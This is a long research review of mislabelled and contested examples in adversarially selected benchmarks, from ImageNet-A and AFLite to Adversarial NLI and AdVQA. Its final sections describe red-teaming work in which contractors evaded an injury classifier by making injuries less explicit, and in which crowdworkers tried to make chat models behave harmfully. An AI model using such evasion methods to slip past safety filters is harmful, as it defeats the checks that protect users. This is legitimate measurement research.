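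The curve was also too low on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common of about 50 human votes. The strictest screens left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). The curve was off by 10.1 points on average, or 4.7 when Guo counted only screens that left at least 50 images. CIFAR-10 is easy for current classifiers, and the best one Guo used errs on 0.8% of the test set, the same rate as the labels. The models therefore get few correctly labelled images wrong, so mislabelled images make up a large share of those the screens leave. That share is smaller on ImageNet, where models still get many correctly labelled images wrong, such as crowded scenes and near-identical species.

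### Questions with disputed answers

In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. The share was typically 44% among questions that a single vision-language model failed, 59% among those that three models all failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. The ImageNet curve, with only the starting share changed, predicted these shares to within 1.6 percentage points on average.

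One question that all six models failed asks why an animal's stripe looks the way it does. The official answer is "photoshop", which one of the ten people gave. The other people's answers included "heredity", "painted" and "birth defect", while the models' answers included "genetics" and "camouflage". Relabelling could not find the right answer, so a disputed answer in VQA v2 is closer to a contested input than to a label error.

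Part of the rise occurs because selecting questions that models fail leaves a smaller share of yes/no questions, which almost never have disputed answers. Models fail these less often than open questions, at least partly because there are fewer ways to get them wrong. But selection also raises the share of disputed questions within each type where disputes are common, from 20% to 52% for questions about numbers and from 34% to 79% for other open questions.

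### Why ImageNet-A is an exception

Guo drew 200 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs at random and had one volunteer judge the labels without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 and found that 10% of those had a wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 16%. The volunteer also missed some errors on images with known answers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14%. Neither figure is clearly above ImageNet's 11.1%, so the sample doesn't show that ImageNet-A has a higher rate of wrong labels. The 60 undecided images make the result less certain, because the error rate across all 200 would be 7% if all their labels were right and 37% if all were wrong.

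The likely reason is that, after the screen, ImageNet-A's annotators selected images that clearly showed a single object of the right class. This removes the wrong labels and the crowded scenes, which together made up 87% of the images left when all 66 classifiers had to fail.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A amplifies ImageNet's errors, which seems to contradict this result, but they compare two figures that measure different things. Among images on which two strong models agreed, the models' shared answer differed from the benchmark's label 14.8% of the time on ImageNet-A, and was wrong 2.57% of the time on ImageNet images of the same classes. The 2.57% measures how often the two models are wrong together, not how often ImageNet's original labels are wrong, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure enrichment. The method does give a minimum of 433 mislabelled images,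 or 5.8% of ImageNet-A, which is consistent with the volunteer's 10%. But that minimum holds only if the two models err together no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images, which is doubtful for a set chosen to defeat classifiers.

ImageNet-A's screen also departs from the curve before any human selection, because its classifiers could choose only among 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's images from those classes, 2.3% survived. According to the curve, about 60% of the survivors of a screen that strict should have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24%.

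In one of Volkov and colleagues' examples, an image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A model that can choose any class will answer "suspension bridge", which doesn't match the label, so the image stays in the set. If the allowed answers included "pier" but not "suspension bridge", the model might well choose "pier", and the image would be removed despite its wrong label. The restriction also removes some correctly labelled images, because a model can no longer confuse them with any of the 800 excluded classes. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The restriction cut the number of images kept by two thirds but barely changed the share with wrong labels, so the lower count did not mean that the screen was better at separating wrong labels from right ones. Still, 24% of the images kept under the restriction had wrong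 labels, compared with 6.5% of the pool.

### ImageNet-Hard and what correction changes

Manual cleaning worked less well for ImageNet-Hard. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look most of them up in the new relabelling. For 32% of those with a settled annotation, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. In the other half, which includes sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions, the same volunteer found wrong labels on 41% of the images they could decide. Some of those images may show objects that nobody could recognise from the photograph, because one source labelled its photographs by how they had been staged.

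The contrast with ImageNet-A suggests that keeping only images that a person has confirmed is safer than removing those that look doubtful, although the two benchmarks also differ in their sources and screens. It also matters who checks the labels. Guo's two AI judges together flagged only one of the 14 ImageNet-A labels that the volunteer had called wrong, but they found about two thirds of the wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard's sketches and staged photographs, so a good result on one set of images did not predict a good result on another.

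Correcting the labels changed scores less than these error rates suggest. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo added the classes that annotators had found to the accepted answers. But this scoring still counts a model as correct when it repeats a wrong label. When Guo accepted only classes that are in the image, and left out images that contain none, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A quarter of the model's former errors became correct, but 13% of its formerly correct answers became errors because they named things that were not in the image. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places in the ranking.

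Only a minority of the images that survive the screen are real model failures. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers fail on 5,735 ImageNet images, and 42% of these have a wrong label. Guo scored 36 models not used in the screen, which got an average of 22% of these images right. According to both relabellings, 444 of the images show only the labelled class. The 36 models averaged 44% on those, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. When the screen required all 66 classifiers to fail, 1,892 images survived, and both relabellings confirmed only 41 of them as showing just the labelled class. Anyone who wants a few hundred reliable hard images therefore has to start with several thousand apparently hard ones.

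### An earlier study that found few label errors

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) concluded instead that label errors play only a minor part in why models tend to get the same images right and the same images wrong. They ran 11 very different networks on ImageNet's validation images. All of the networks, or all but one, were right on 46% of the images and wrong on another 11.5%, which the paper calls impossible.

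Meding and colleagues identified label errors with an automatic detector, and such tools miss many errors that people find by checking every image. When Guo replayed ImageNet-D's rule on ImageNet, it kept 10.8% of the images, a share similar to that of the impossible group, and 41% of the images it kept had a wrong label. Label errors probably account for much more of the impossible group than Meding and colleagues thought.

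Their other finding holds up better. They showed eight people 300 images and asked how many kinds of object each contained, whether one was the main subject, and whether the presentation was unusual. After they removed the known label errors, models were right 64% of the time on images with a clear main subject, 37% on images without one, and 34% on images with a very odd presentation. This is consistent with Guo's surviving images, 26% of which show several labelled objects. A single label for an image with several objects is partly arbitrary, so benchmark builders have little reason to count another answer as a failure.

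### AFLite and the filtering of text

Researchers were filtering text datasets with models well before anyone had measured error enrichment in images. Language models had learned shortcuts, such as guessing an answer from single words without relating the two sentences, and builders wanted to remove examples that a shortcut could solve. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it and applied it to other datasets, including SNLI, the inference dataset that Bowman and colleagues had built. On SNLI it works as follows:

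1. Train a language model on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Draw 50,000 of the remaining examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers and labels, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with 64 random draws.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of times a classifier predicted its recorded label divided by the number of times a classifier made a prediction for it.
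4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to 10,000 at a time, provided that the score is at least 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with what is left, and stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach the threshold.

AFLite has the same weakness as a failure screen, although it does not test directly for model failure. If an example has a wrong label and the classifiers keep predicting the right one, its score stays near zero and AFLite never removes it. It does remove examples whose wrong labels the classifiers can predict. When Le Bras and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels in artificial data, AFLite removed most of those examples. They had planted features that revealed the class, so the classifiers could probably predict the flipped labels too.

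Filtering with AFLite reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, and the accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The human score also fell, from 88.1% to 82.3%, 80.3% and 77.8% as Le Bras and colleagues used stronger models in the filter's first step. They calculated the human score from the five labels that each test pair already had. Those labels also determine the gold label, so the lower score means that people agree less often on the remaining examples, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong. One pair that AFLite kept matches a description of an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the sentence "A man giving a speech". The recorded label is neutral, but many readers would choose entailment.

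Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are simply easy, but the examples it keeps are not just noise. On a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on a filtered set of 182,000 examples and 88.4% after training on all 550,000.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined what such a filter does to a test set. They trained the linear classifiers only on training data and used them to remove easy examples from the test data. They repeated this with 18 language models, from small models related to BERT to the largest versions of DeBERTa, on two inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

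Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset that covers more kinds of text than SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On both inference datasets, agreement among the five original annotators also fell almost steadily as the filter model got stronger. The number of surviving examples did not fall steadily, so the drop in agreement cannot be due only to stricter selection. The examples removed in the first round had high agreement whichever filter model Phang and colleagues used.

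The ranking of the 18 models changed from one filter to the next. Their scores fell within a range of about ten points, so a few examples could move a model several places, and annotators agreed least on those examples. A model also dropped several places when the same pretrained model had done the filtering. Using one company's model as the filter would therefore put that company at a disadvantage.

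Phang and colleagues say they could not tell why agreement was low. The surviving examples might be difficult, so careless people get them wrong, or they might be ambiguous or mislabelled. Five votes per example are too few to distinguish these cases, since the contested parachute pair and the mislabelled headphones pair both began as three-to-two splits. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for low-agreement examples and scoring models on how well they predict the whole distribution of answers.

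In more recent text benchmarks, the answer key can be wrong even when no annotator misjudged anything. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose written solution gives the answer 6. The program that extracted the answers took the last boxed number, 12, so 6 is marked wrong. In a question about logical fallacies, all 120 model responses chose one of two options that name the same fallacy, but the key accepts only one of them. Unlike annotators' mistakes, an extraction bug gives models no pattern to learn. Any screen that keeps the questions models get wrong will therefore keep one like the first, provided the models can solve it and have not memorised the key.

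## When people write inputs to fool a model

A failure screen starts with inputs that already have labels, but in adversarial data collection the same person writes the input and decides its label. Most projects therefore have other people check each claimed failure, and these checks are some of the best evidence on how well people label such inputs.

### One round of *Adversarial NLI*

Nie and colleagues hired writers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In round 2, one writer received a passage that describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, so the writer needed a sentence that the passage makes definitely false but that the model would label differently. The writer's sentence, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", fooled the model, which labeled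 it entailment.

Two verifiers then labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, so a third verifier broke the tie by choosing contradiction. Because two of the three verifiers agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a confirmed model failure.

If two verifiers agreed on a label other than the writer's, they overruled the writer, and Nie and colleagues used the pair only for training. Nie and colleagues discarded the pair if no two verifiers agreed. The development and test sets therefore contain only confirmed failures. The training set also contains the sentences that did not fool the model, about four fifths of everything the writers produced, and nobody checked the labels on those sentences.

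### Why verifiers confirmed only half of the claims

Nie and colleagues report the model's error rate before and after verification. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of claimed failures that verifiers confirmed.

| Round | Claimed failures per 100 sentences | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68 | 18.33 | 11.35 | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59 | 8.07 | 8.52 | 49% |
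| 3 | 17.47 | 8.60 | 8.87 | 49% |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79 | 6.92 | 7.87 | 47% |

Between the first two rounds, Nie and colleagues replaced the model with a stronger one. Confirmed failures fell by 56%, but unconfirmed claims fell by only 25%. The disagreement formula predicts this, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes while doubtful labels stay about as common. But writers in the second round also had ten tries instead of five, which gave anyone who was stuck more chances to submit something arguable, and the pay and the passages changed too. The share of claims confirmed then barely moved in round 3, so the only evidence for a trend is the change between rounds 1 and 2.

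An unconfirmed claim need not have a wrong label, because the verifiers may have been careless. Their votes on the confirmed pairs help to test this. In round 3, verifiers gave the writer's label 83.9% of the time on those pairs. At most one of the first two verifiers can have dissented on a confirmed pair, so about 32% of the confirmed pairs must have had a split vote, like the one about melee weapons. (The figures for rounds 1 and 2 are 28% and 31%.)

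Random verifier errors explain only a minority of the rejections in round 3. If every claim had been correct and verifiers erred only at random, each verifier would have to err about 24% of the time to split the vote on 32% of the confirmed pairs. The two-out-of-three rule would still confirm 86% of the claims, far more than the 49% that passed. The remaining rejections must come from sentences that verifiers were much more likely to reject, because the writer's label was wrong, the sentence was contested, or the right answer was hard enough that most people missed it. The published figures aren't enough to separate these three causes.

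### Agreement before and after the filter

People agreed about as much on the confirmed pairs as they do on ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators. It was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. But these values cover only the development and test sets, from which verification had already removed the worst disagreements.

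The confirmation rates limit how often verifiers could have agreed with writers across all the claims. If a claim failed, at most one of the first two verifiers had sided with the writer. Even if both had sided with the writer on every confirmed claim, average agreement could not have exceeded 81% in round 1 or 75% in round 3. The figure was 85.8% in SNLI, whose pairs were not selected for model failure. Agreement was therefore lower on the inputs that writers claimed had fooled the model, by at least 11 percentage points in round 3. Some of the gap may come from the passages, which are much longer than SNLI's one-sentence captions.

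After verification, few labels looked wrong to an expert. The linguist who reviewed the development data for Williams and colleagues disagreed with the label on 3.3% of the pairs in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and thought that about 3% overall could reasonably take more than one label. Verifiers' votes had split on far more of the confirmed pairs, roughly a third, so most of the dissenting verifiers had apparently missed an answer that an expert found clear.

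The expert may have been lenient, though, because tagging the kinds of reasoning that lead to the recorded label meant knowing that label in advance, and it is easier to accept an answer than to find it. In one example, the passage says that Greg gave a survey "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The writer's sentence, labeled a contradiction, said that he gave some of it, and both verifiers agreed with the label. "Some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation, but logically anyone who gives all of the information also gives some of it, so the model's answer, entailment, is defensible. The expert tagged the pair as a tricky inference.

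### Why AdVQA has fewer disputed answers than ordinary data

Questions about photographs provide the strongest evidence that failures need not be hard to label. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had writers question a model about a picture until it gave a wrong answer. The writers asked 75,669 questions and reported 33,074 failures. Two validators, with a third to break ties, judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. They confirmed 28,522 failures, or 86% of those reported. Ten new annotators then answered each of these questions, producing the AdVQA dataset.

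People agreed with one another more on AdVQA than on VQA v2, the ordinary dataset. Human accuracy, scored against other people's answers, was 91% on the AdVQA test set and 81% on the VQA v2 test set. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. This is more surprising because yes/no questions, which almost never have disputed answers, make up only 18% of AdVQA but 38% of VQA v2. Among questions that ask for neither a yes or no nor a number, 19.7% had disputed answers in AdVQA and 33.4% in VQA v2.

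After seeing the result, Guo proposed that the validity check had removed ambiguous questions. For instance, validators were supposed to reject "What is the person doing?" if the picture showed several people doing different things. Sheng and colleagues suggest that writers had to be more specific to be sure the model was wrong, and their questions were indeed longer, averaging 7.8 words compared with 6.3. They also mention differences in procedure and statistical noise as possible explanations.

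The model's weaknesses probably also matter. Vision models of the time were bad at counting and at reading text in pictures, which most people do well. One writer asked what was written on the side of a boat, and all ten annotators answered "sanssouci". When a model fails at something people find easy, searching for its failures turns up inputs that people label reliably. The model was also often wrong, on 38% of the questions even after validation, compared with under 10% of the sentences in *Adversarial NLI*. Under the disagreement formula, most apparent failures of such a weak model are real, which is consistent with the higher share that validators confirmed. Writers facing a model that can count and read signs would have to look for other weaknesses, and might find fewer questions that are easy for people.

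Some disputed questions still passed validation. The model that writers had tried to fool scored 10.3% on AdVQA's test questions, although validators had judged its answer to every one wrong. An answer earns credit only if at least one of the ten annotators also gave it, so on at least a tenth of the questions, an annotator independently gave the answer that validators had rejected. On the questions where all ten annotators agreed, the model scored 0.1%.

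### Machine-selected and human-written sentences in DynaSent

In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of selection on one task, judging whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. In round 1, they drew sentences from restaurant and business reviews. Half came from one-star reviews that a model had classified as positive or five-star reviews that it had classified as negative. In round 2, people wrote sentences to fool a stronger model, mostly by editing a sentence from a real review. Five annotators labelled each sentence in both rounds, with "mixed" as a fourth option.

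Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the machine-selected sentences and between 0.67 and 0.68 for the human-written ones. These figures cover only the development and test sets, which include only sentences on which at least four of the five annotators agreed. That rule alone guarantees a kappa of about 0.4. Potts and colleagues also stopped using annotators who disagreed with the majority too often, and replaced those annotators' labels.

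In the complete data, no label won a majority on 10% of the machine-selected sentences and 11% of the human-written ones. But the majority chose "mixed" for only 4% of the machine-selected sentences, compared with 17% of the human-written ones. Writers had exploited a limit of the task. The model could not answer "mixed", however it was trained, so it was bound to mislabel a sentence that combined praise with complaint. One writer submitted "That book was good. I need to get rid of it." Three annotators called it mixed, one negative and one positive.

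### How GAHD settled its definition

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected GAHD, a set of about 11,000 German examples labelled as hate speech or not. They told annotators to write only clear cases. A second annotator labelled each example, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 in the first round, 0.99 on the 138 examples that annotators wrote in the second, and 0.89 in the last.

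The first round still produced 208 disagreements, many of them due to gaps in the definition. For example, the guidelines protected migrants, but it was unclear whether this included migrants from the United States or France. The researchers decided to protect only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation in German-speaking countries, and an expert then adjusted the labels from the first round. They also gave rules for quoted hate speech and for calls to violence against unnamed groups. Clearer rules probably explain some of the later agreement, though Goldzycher and colleagues point out that different annotators contributed different amounts in each round. A rule can give a contested input a right answer, but that answer depends on what the researchers chose.

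In the second round, annotators also checked German translations of examples from Dynahate, an English hate speech set that other researchers had collected in the same way. The third round used a failure screen, in which Goldzycher and colleagues ran their classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers. They chose newspapers because these rarely print hate speech, so nearly everything the classifier flagged would be a false alarm. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences and labeled 87 as hate speech. An expert overturned 40 of those 87 labels. All 40 came from one annotator, who had mostly counted hatred of unprotected groups and hate speech that the newspaper was only reporting.

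Those 40 errors are 46% of the "hate speech" labels but only about 1% of the sentences that annotators checked, so the problem would barely have shown up in overall accuracy. The expert did not review the other 3,140 labels, so nobody knows how much hate speech the annotators missed.

### What verification throws away

Verification produces clean datasets because it selects inputs on which people agree. The table shows how often an input would pass under the rule in *Adversarial NLI*, and under DynaSent's stricter rule for its development and test sets, if each verifier independently had the same chance of giving the writer's label.

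| Chance that one person gives the writer's label | Passes if two of three agree | Passes if four of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% |

Suppose each annotator has a 95% chance of agreeing with a clear claim and a 30% chance of agreeing with a doubtful one. If half of the claims are clear and half are doubtful, the two-of-three rule confirms 60% of them, and 18% of those are doubtful. The four-of-five rule confirms 50%, and only 3% of those are doubtful. A stricter rule therefore works very well if the doubtful claims are wrong.

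But the four-of-five rule considers only the votes, not the reasons for them. A writer may have found a real failure on an input with a clear answer that only 30% of people would get right in the time they spend on it. The rule would discard 97% of such inputs, although an expert would side with the writer every time. These are also the failures that an ordinary user is least likely to notice. The rule also discards contested inputs, which may leave a model trained on the rest overconfident, and it easily passes a wrong label that most people would also choose.

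Some model failures never reach a verifier. In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage, and somebody has to decide whether its answer matches the question writer's. *Beat the AI* (2020) used this task, and Sheng and colleagues report that its question writers claimed to have fooled the model RoBERTa with 44% of their questions. The web platform Dynabench accepts the model's answer if it shares enough words with the question writer's, so "New York" can match "New York City".

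In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions to fool a model on this platform. They judged that the platform scored 12 of them wrongly. For ten of these, it marked a wrong answer from the model as right. For instance, when they asked what a film producer was working on, the model named the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the correct answer was a sequel to it. The other two errors came from the writers' mistakes in marking the answer. The platform therefore missed 10 of the model's 55 real failures before anyone could verify them.

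Romero Diaz and colleagues then exploited the rule by asking for more detail than the model tended to give. They had noticed that it preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but they wanted "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". Whether that is a failure depends on how much detail a reader needs. They also admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural.

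### Whether these sets make fair benchmarks

Phang and colleagues objected that a machine-filtered test set can be unfair to the model that did the filtering. The same objection applies to sets that people write to fool a model. The RoBERTa models that writers tried to fool in round 3 of *Adversarial NLI* scored 20.4% on that round's test set, below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, an older model trained on nearly the same data, scored 33.4%. But RoBERTa did better on SNLI, by 92.9% to 90.9%, so a developer who trusted the adversarial test would have picked the weaker model.

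The penalty can even be specific to one copy of a model. Sheng and colleagues retrained the model their writers had attacked from a different random start, and its score on AdVQA rose from 10.3% to 26.6%, about the same as most other models. Part of the rise may be because they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of the retrained model.

Comparisons between models and people have a similar problem. Potts and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models trailed people's estimated scores by far more on *Adversarial NLI* than on any other benchmark. The selection widens that gap by lowering models' scores and raising people's, because the test set keeps only inputs that the model got wrong and on which most verifiers agreed with the writer. The human score is therefore weak evidence of how well people would label everything that writers claimed had fooled the model.

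## Safety classifiers and red teaming

Developers of safety filters aim for failure rates so low that a handful of doubtful labels can change the result. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They used injuries in stories as a stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause. They assumed that people could reliably recognise a failure in any new example, and chose injuries partly because non-experts should find them easy to spot.

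### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues used a language model trained on fan fiction to add a fourth sentence to three sentences of a story. They call the three sentences and their continuation a snippet. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times.

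They told annotators to answer "yes" if, on "the most natural interpretation of the text", the last sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death counted as injuries. A longer document covered edge cases.

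More than 100 people, mostly contractors, labelled snippets, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Annotators had to match the researchers' labels on ten snippets, and the researchers audited some of their later work. The researchers did not tell annotators where a snippet came from. In the training data, 89% of the snippets had a single label, and an "unsure" label counted as an injury. In the test data, two people labelled every snippet, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements.

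Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 ordinary snippets. They then added three batches of adversarial examples: 1,492 that contractors wrote, 12,514 that a language model produced by paraphrasing the contractors' examples, and 4,904 that contractors rewrote with the help of an editing tool. Annotators labelled all the adversarial examples too.

### How often two annotators disagreed

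The two annotators disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary test snippets, or 0.391%. They disagreed on 351 adversarial snippets, or 10.2%, a rate 26 times as high. Ziegler and colleagues don't report kappa, but a reader can estimate it by assuming that each annotator answered "yes" at the same rate as "yes" appears in the final labels.

| | Ordinary snippets | Adversarial snippets |
|---|---|---|
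| Final label is "injury" | 2.4% | 84% |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.391% | 10.2% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Estimated kappa | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement where at least one annotator saw an injury | 14–16% | 11–12% |

Kappa falls from 0.92 on ordinary snippets to 0.62 on adversarial ones. But when at least one annotator saw an injury in an ordinary snippet, the other disagreed about one time in seven, which is no better than on the adversarial snippets. Nearly all of the agreement on ordinary snippets comes from the easy, harmless ones. The adversarial set has almost no obviously harmless snippets, which explains much of the 26-fold gap. When at least one annotator saw no injury in an adversarial snippet, the other disagreed between 39% and 64% of the time, compared with 0.4% on ordinary ones.

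The figures in the adversarial column are uncertain. If 351 disagreements are 10.2% of the total, there were about 3,440 snippets, but the 84% injurious share comes from a test set of 1,584, and it is unclear what the others were. If half of the larger pool were injurious, kappa would be about 0.80, and the last row would rise to 17–20%. If all 351 disagreements fell within the 1,584, annotators would have disagreed on 22% of them, kappa would be about 0.18, and the last row would rise to 22–26%. Under all of these assumptions, annotators disagreed more on adversarial snippets than on ordinary ones, but at most about twice as often where an injury was in question.

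Annotators also could not answer "unsure". The ordinary test set lacked that option because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the annotators, and Ziegler and colleagues removed it from the adversarial test set for consistency. They say that annotators labeled many borderline snippets "yes" as a result, so the 84% overstates how many of the snippets clearly involved injuries.

### Why contractors wrote borderline injuries

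Contractors who used the editing tool started from a violent snippet and had to lower the classifier's score below a limit while keeping it clear that someone was injured. They saw the score change as they typed, but learned only later, if at all, whether other people still saw an injury. The easiest way to lower the score is often to make the injury less explicit, which also makes human readers less sure that anyone was injured.

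In one test snippet, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound a man. In the last sentence, Sara receives a message that predicts snow. A careful reader will conclude that John has wounded the man, but a hurried reader may miss this. Another snippet ends with thick cords running between a man in bed and "the care mechanisms". He may be badly hurt, but this isn't explicit, and careful readers could disagree about the most natural interpretation.

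According to a draft of the paper, other annotators at first labeled 40% of the rewrites "yes", 30% "unsure" and 30% "no", so they doubted or rejected most of what contractors had submitted as injuries. The researchers then showed contractors the labels for some of their examples and monitored how many got a "yes". By the end, 70% were labeled "yes", 20% "unsure" and 10% "no". The share of "yes" labels rose because contractors learned what annotators would accept, whereas in *Adversarial NLI* the share of claims that verifiers confirmed fell after the first round. Many of the "yes" snippets were still borderline under the definition, according to the draft.

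The injuries also became milder as the classifier improved. Ziegler and colleagues had one researcher rate ten rewrites against each classifier for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier the contractor had attacked. The average rating was lower for classifiers with more adversarial training. The worst rewrite against the first classifier reveals that a character has lost a hand, while the worst against the final one implies that a character's father had died earlier. One person's ratings of 40 snippets are weak evidence, but they match what the researchers noticed throughout the project.

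Clear failures still existed after the classifier improved. A researcher using the same tool as the contractors took about an hour to find a snippet that the classifier passed although a character in it unambiguously dies. The improvement might partly explain why contractors found borderline cases, but they also had no particular reason to look for clear failures. The researchers later accepted that the contractors had followed the instructions, and said they should have rewarded the most blatant injuries instead.

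Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the definition of injury had turned out to be "expansive". Counting ambiguous snippets as injuries made sense in training because it gave the filter a safety margin, but in testing it made the classifier's score depend on cases that people also found hard to judge. He would have preferred a narrow definition for testing and a wider one for training.

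The classifier also failed to learn the contractors' examples. After publication, the researchers tried a threshold of 50%, meaning that the classifier had to consider an injury more likely than not. At that threshold, it called more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although 79% of those in the training set counted as injurious. (The paper gives 62%, so the higher figure probably includes the "unsure" labels.)

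Disagreement among annotators can't explain this on its own. Even a classifier that could only recognise such a rewrite should have scored it at around 79%. The researchers blamed a small model and too few human-written examples. The classifier did catch nearly all of the held-out rewrites at the project's much stricter threshold of about 0.2%, so training had raised their scores above that level but rarely to anywhere near 50%. The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the rewrites instead of the injuries in them.

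### A failure rate that rests on four snippets

On ordinary stories, the filter let through an estimated 3.0 injuries per 100,000 continuations with the first classifier (95% confidence interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 with the final classifier (0 to 5.6). Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 test snippets labelled as injuries. Together they missed only four different snippets, which Ziegler and colleagues judged again.

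| What the last sentence says | Missed by | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logan "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting | Final classifier | Probably hurt or ill, but could have been drunk |
| After a fight, someone will have to stay for a couple of nights | Second classifier | Arguably means the injuries are worse than expected, but has other plausible readings |
| The speaker won't die forgotten, "Not like Alex" | First, second and third classifiers | Clearly injurious, because a new character has died |
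| Somebody would do better to remember a past life | All four classifiers | Technically injurious, because it implies an earlier death, but far from a direct description |

Only the sentence about Alex is a clear failure. On the labels as recorded, adversarial training made no measurable difference to ordinary stories. If the other three didn't count, each of the first three classifiers would have missed one injury and the final one none, so adversarial training would have removed the only clear failure in the test. A single snippet is too little evidence for either conclusion, but which one the results favor depends on three doubtful labels.

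The test may also have missed failures, because nobody rechecked snippets that both annotators had called harmless. Suppose that every disagreement on the ordinary snippets was an injury that one annotator had missed, and that annotators missed injuries independently. Each annotator would then have missed about 9% of the injuries, and both would have missed the same 19 or so injuries. If the filter let through two of those 19, the final classifier's failures would double from two to four. The number missed by both would be smaller if some disagreements were false alarms, and larger if most readers miss the same subtle injuries. Either way, this is another case where the failure rate is too small to measure with labels of this quality.

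### Judging attacks on chat models

The injury project had a written definition, but Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, asked 324 crowdworkers to make chat models behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts. After each conversation, the attacker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. Attackers reported succeeding about 35% of the time. They were paid by the hour or by the set of conversations, so nobody earned more by claiming a success.

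To see whether others would agree with the attackers' ratings, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 attempts, half against a model that was only prompted to behave well and half against one trained on human feedback. Three reviewers rated each attempt on the same scale the attackers had used.

| Who is compared | Scale | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | Five points | 0.32 |
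| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

The kappa of 0.32 understates agreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as being as far apart as ratings of 0 and 4. The 0.55 is more informative for judging whether an attack worked. If reviewers called about 35% of the attempts successful, as the attackers did, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers disagreed on about a fifth of the attempts.

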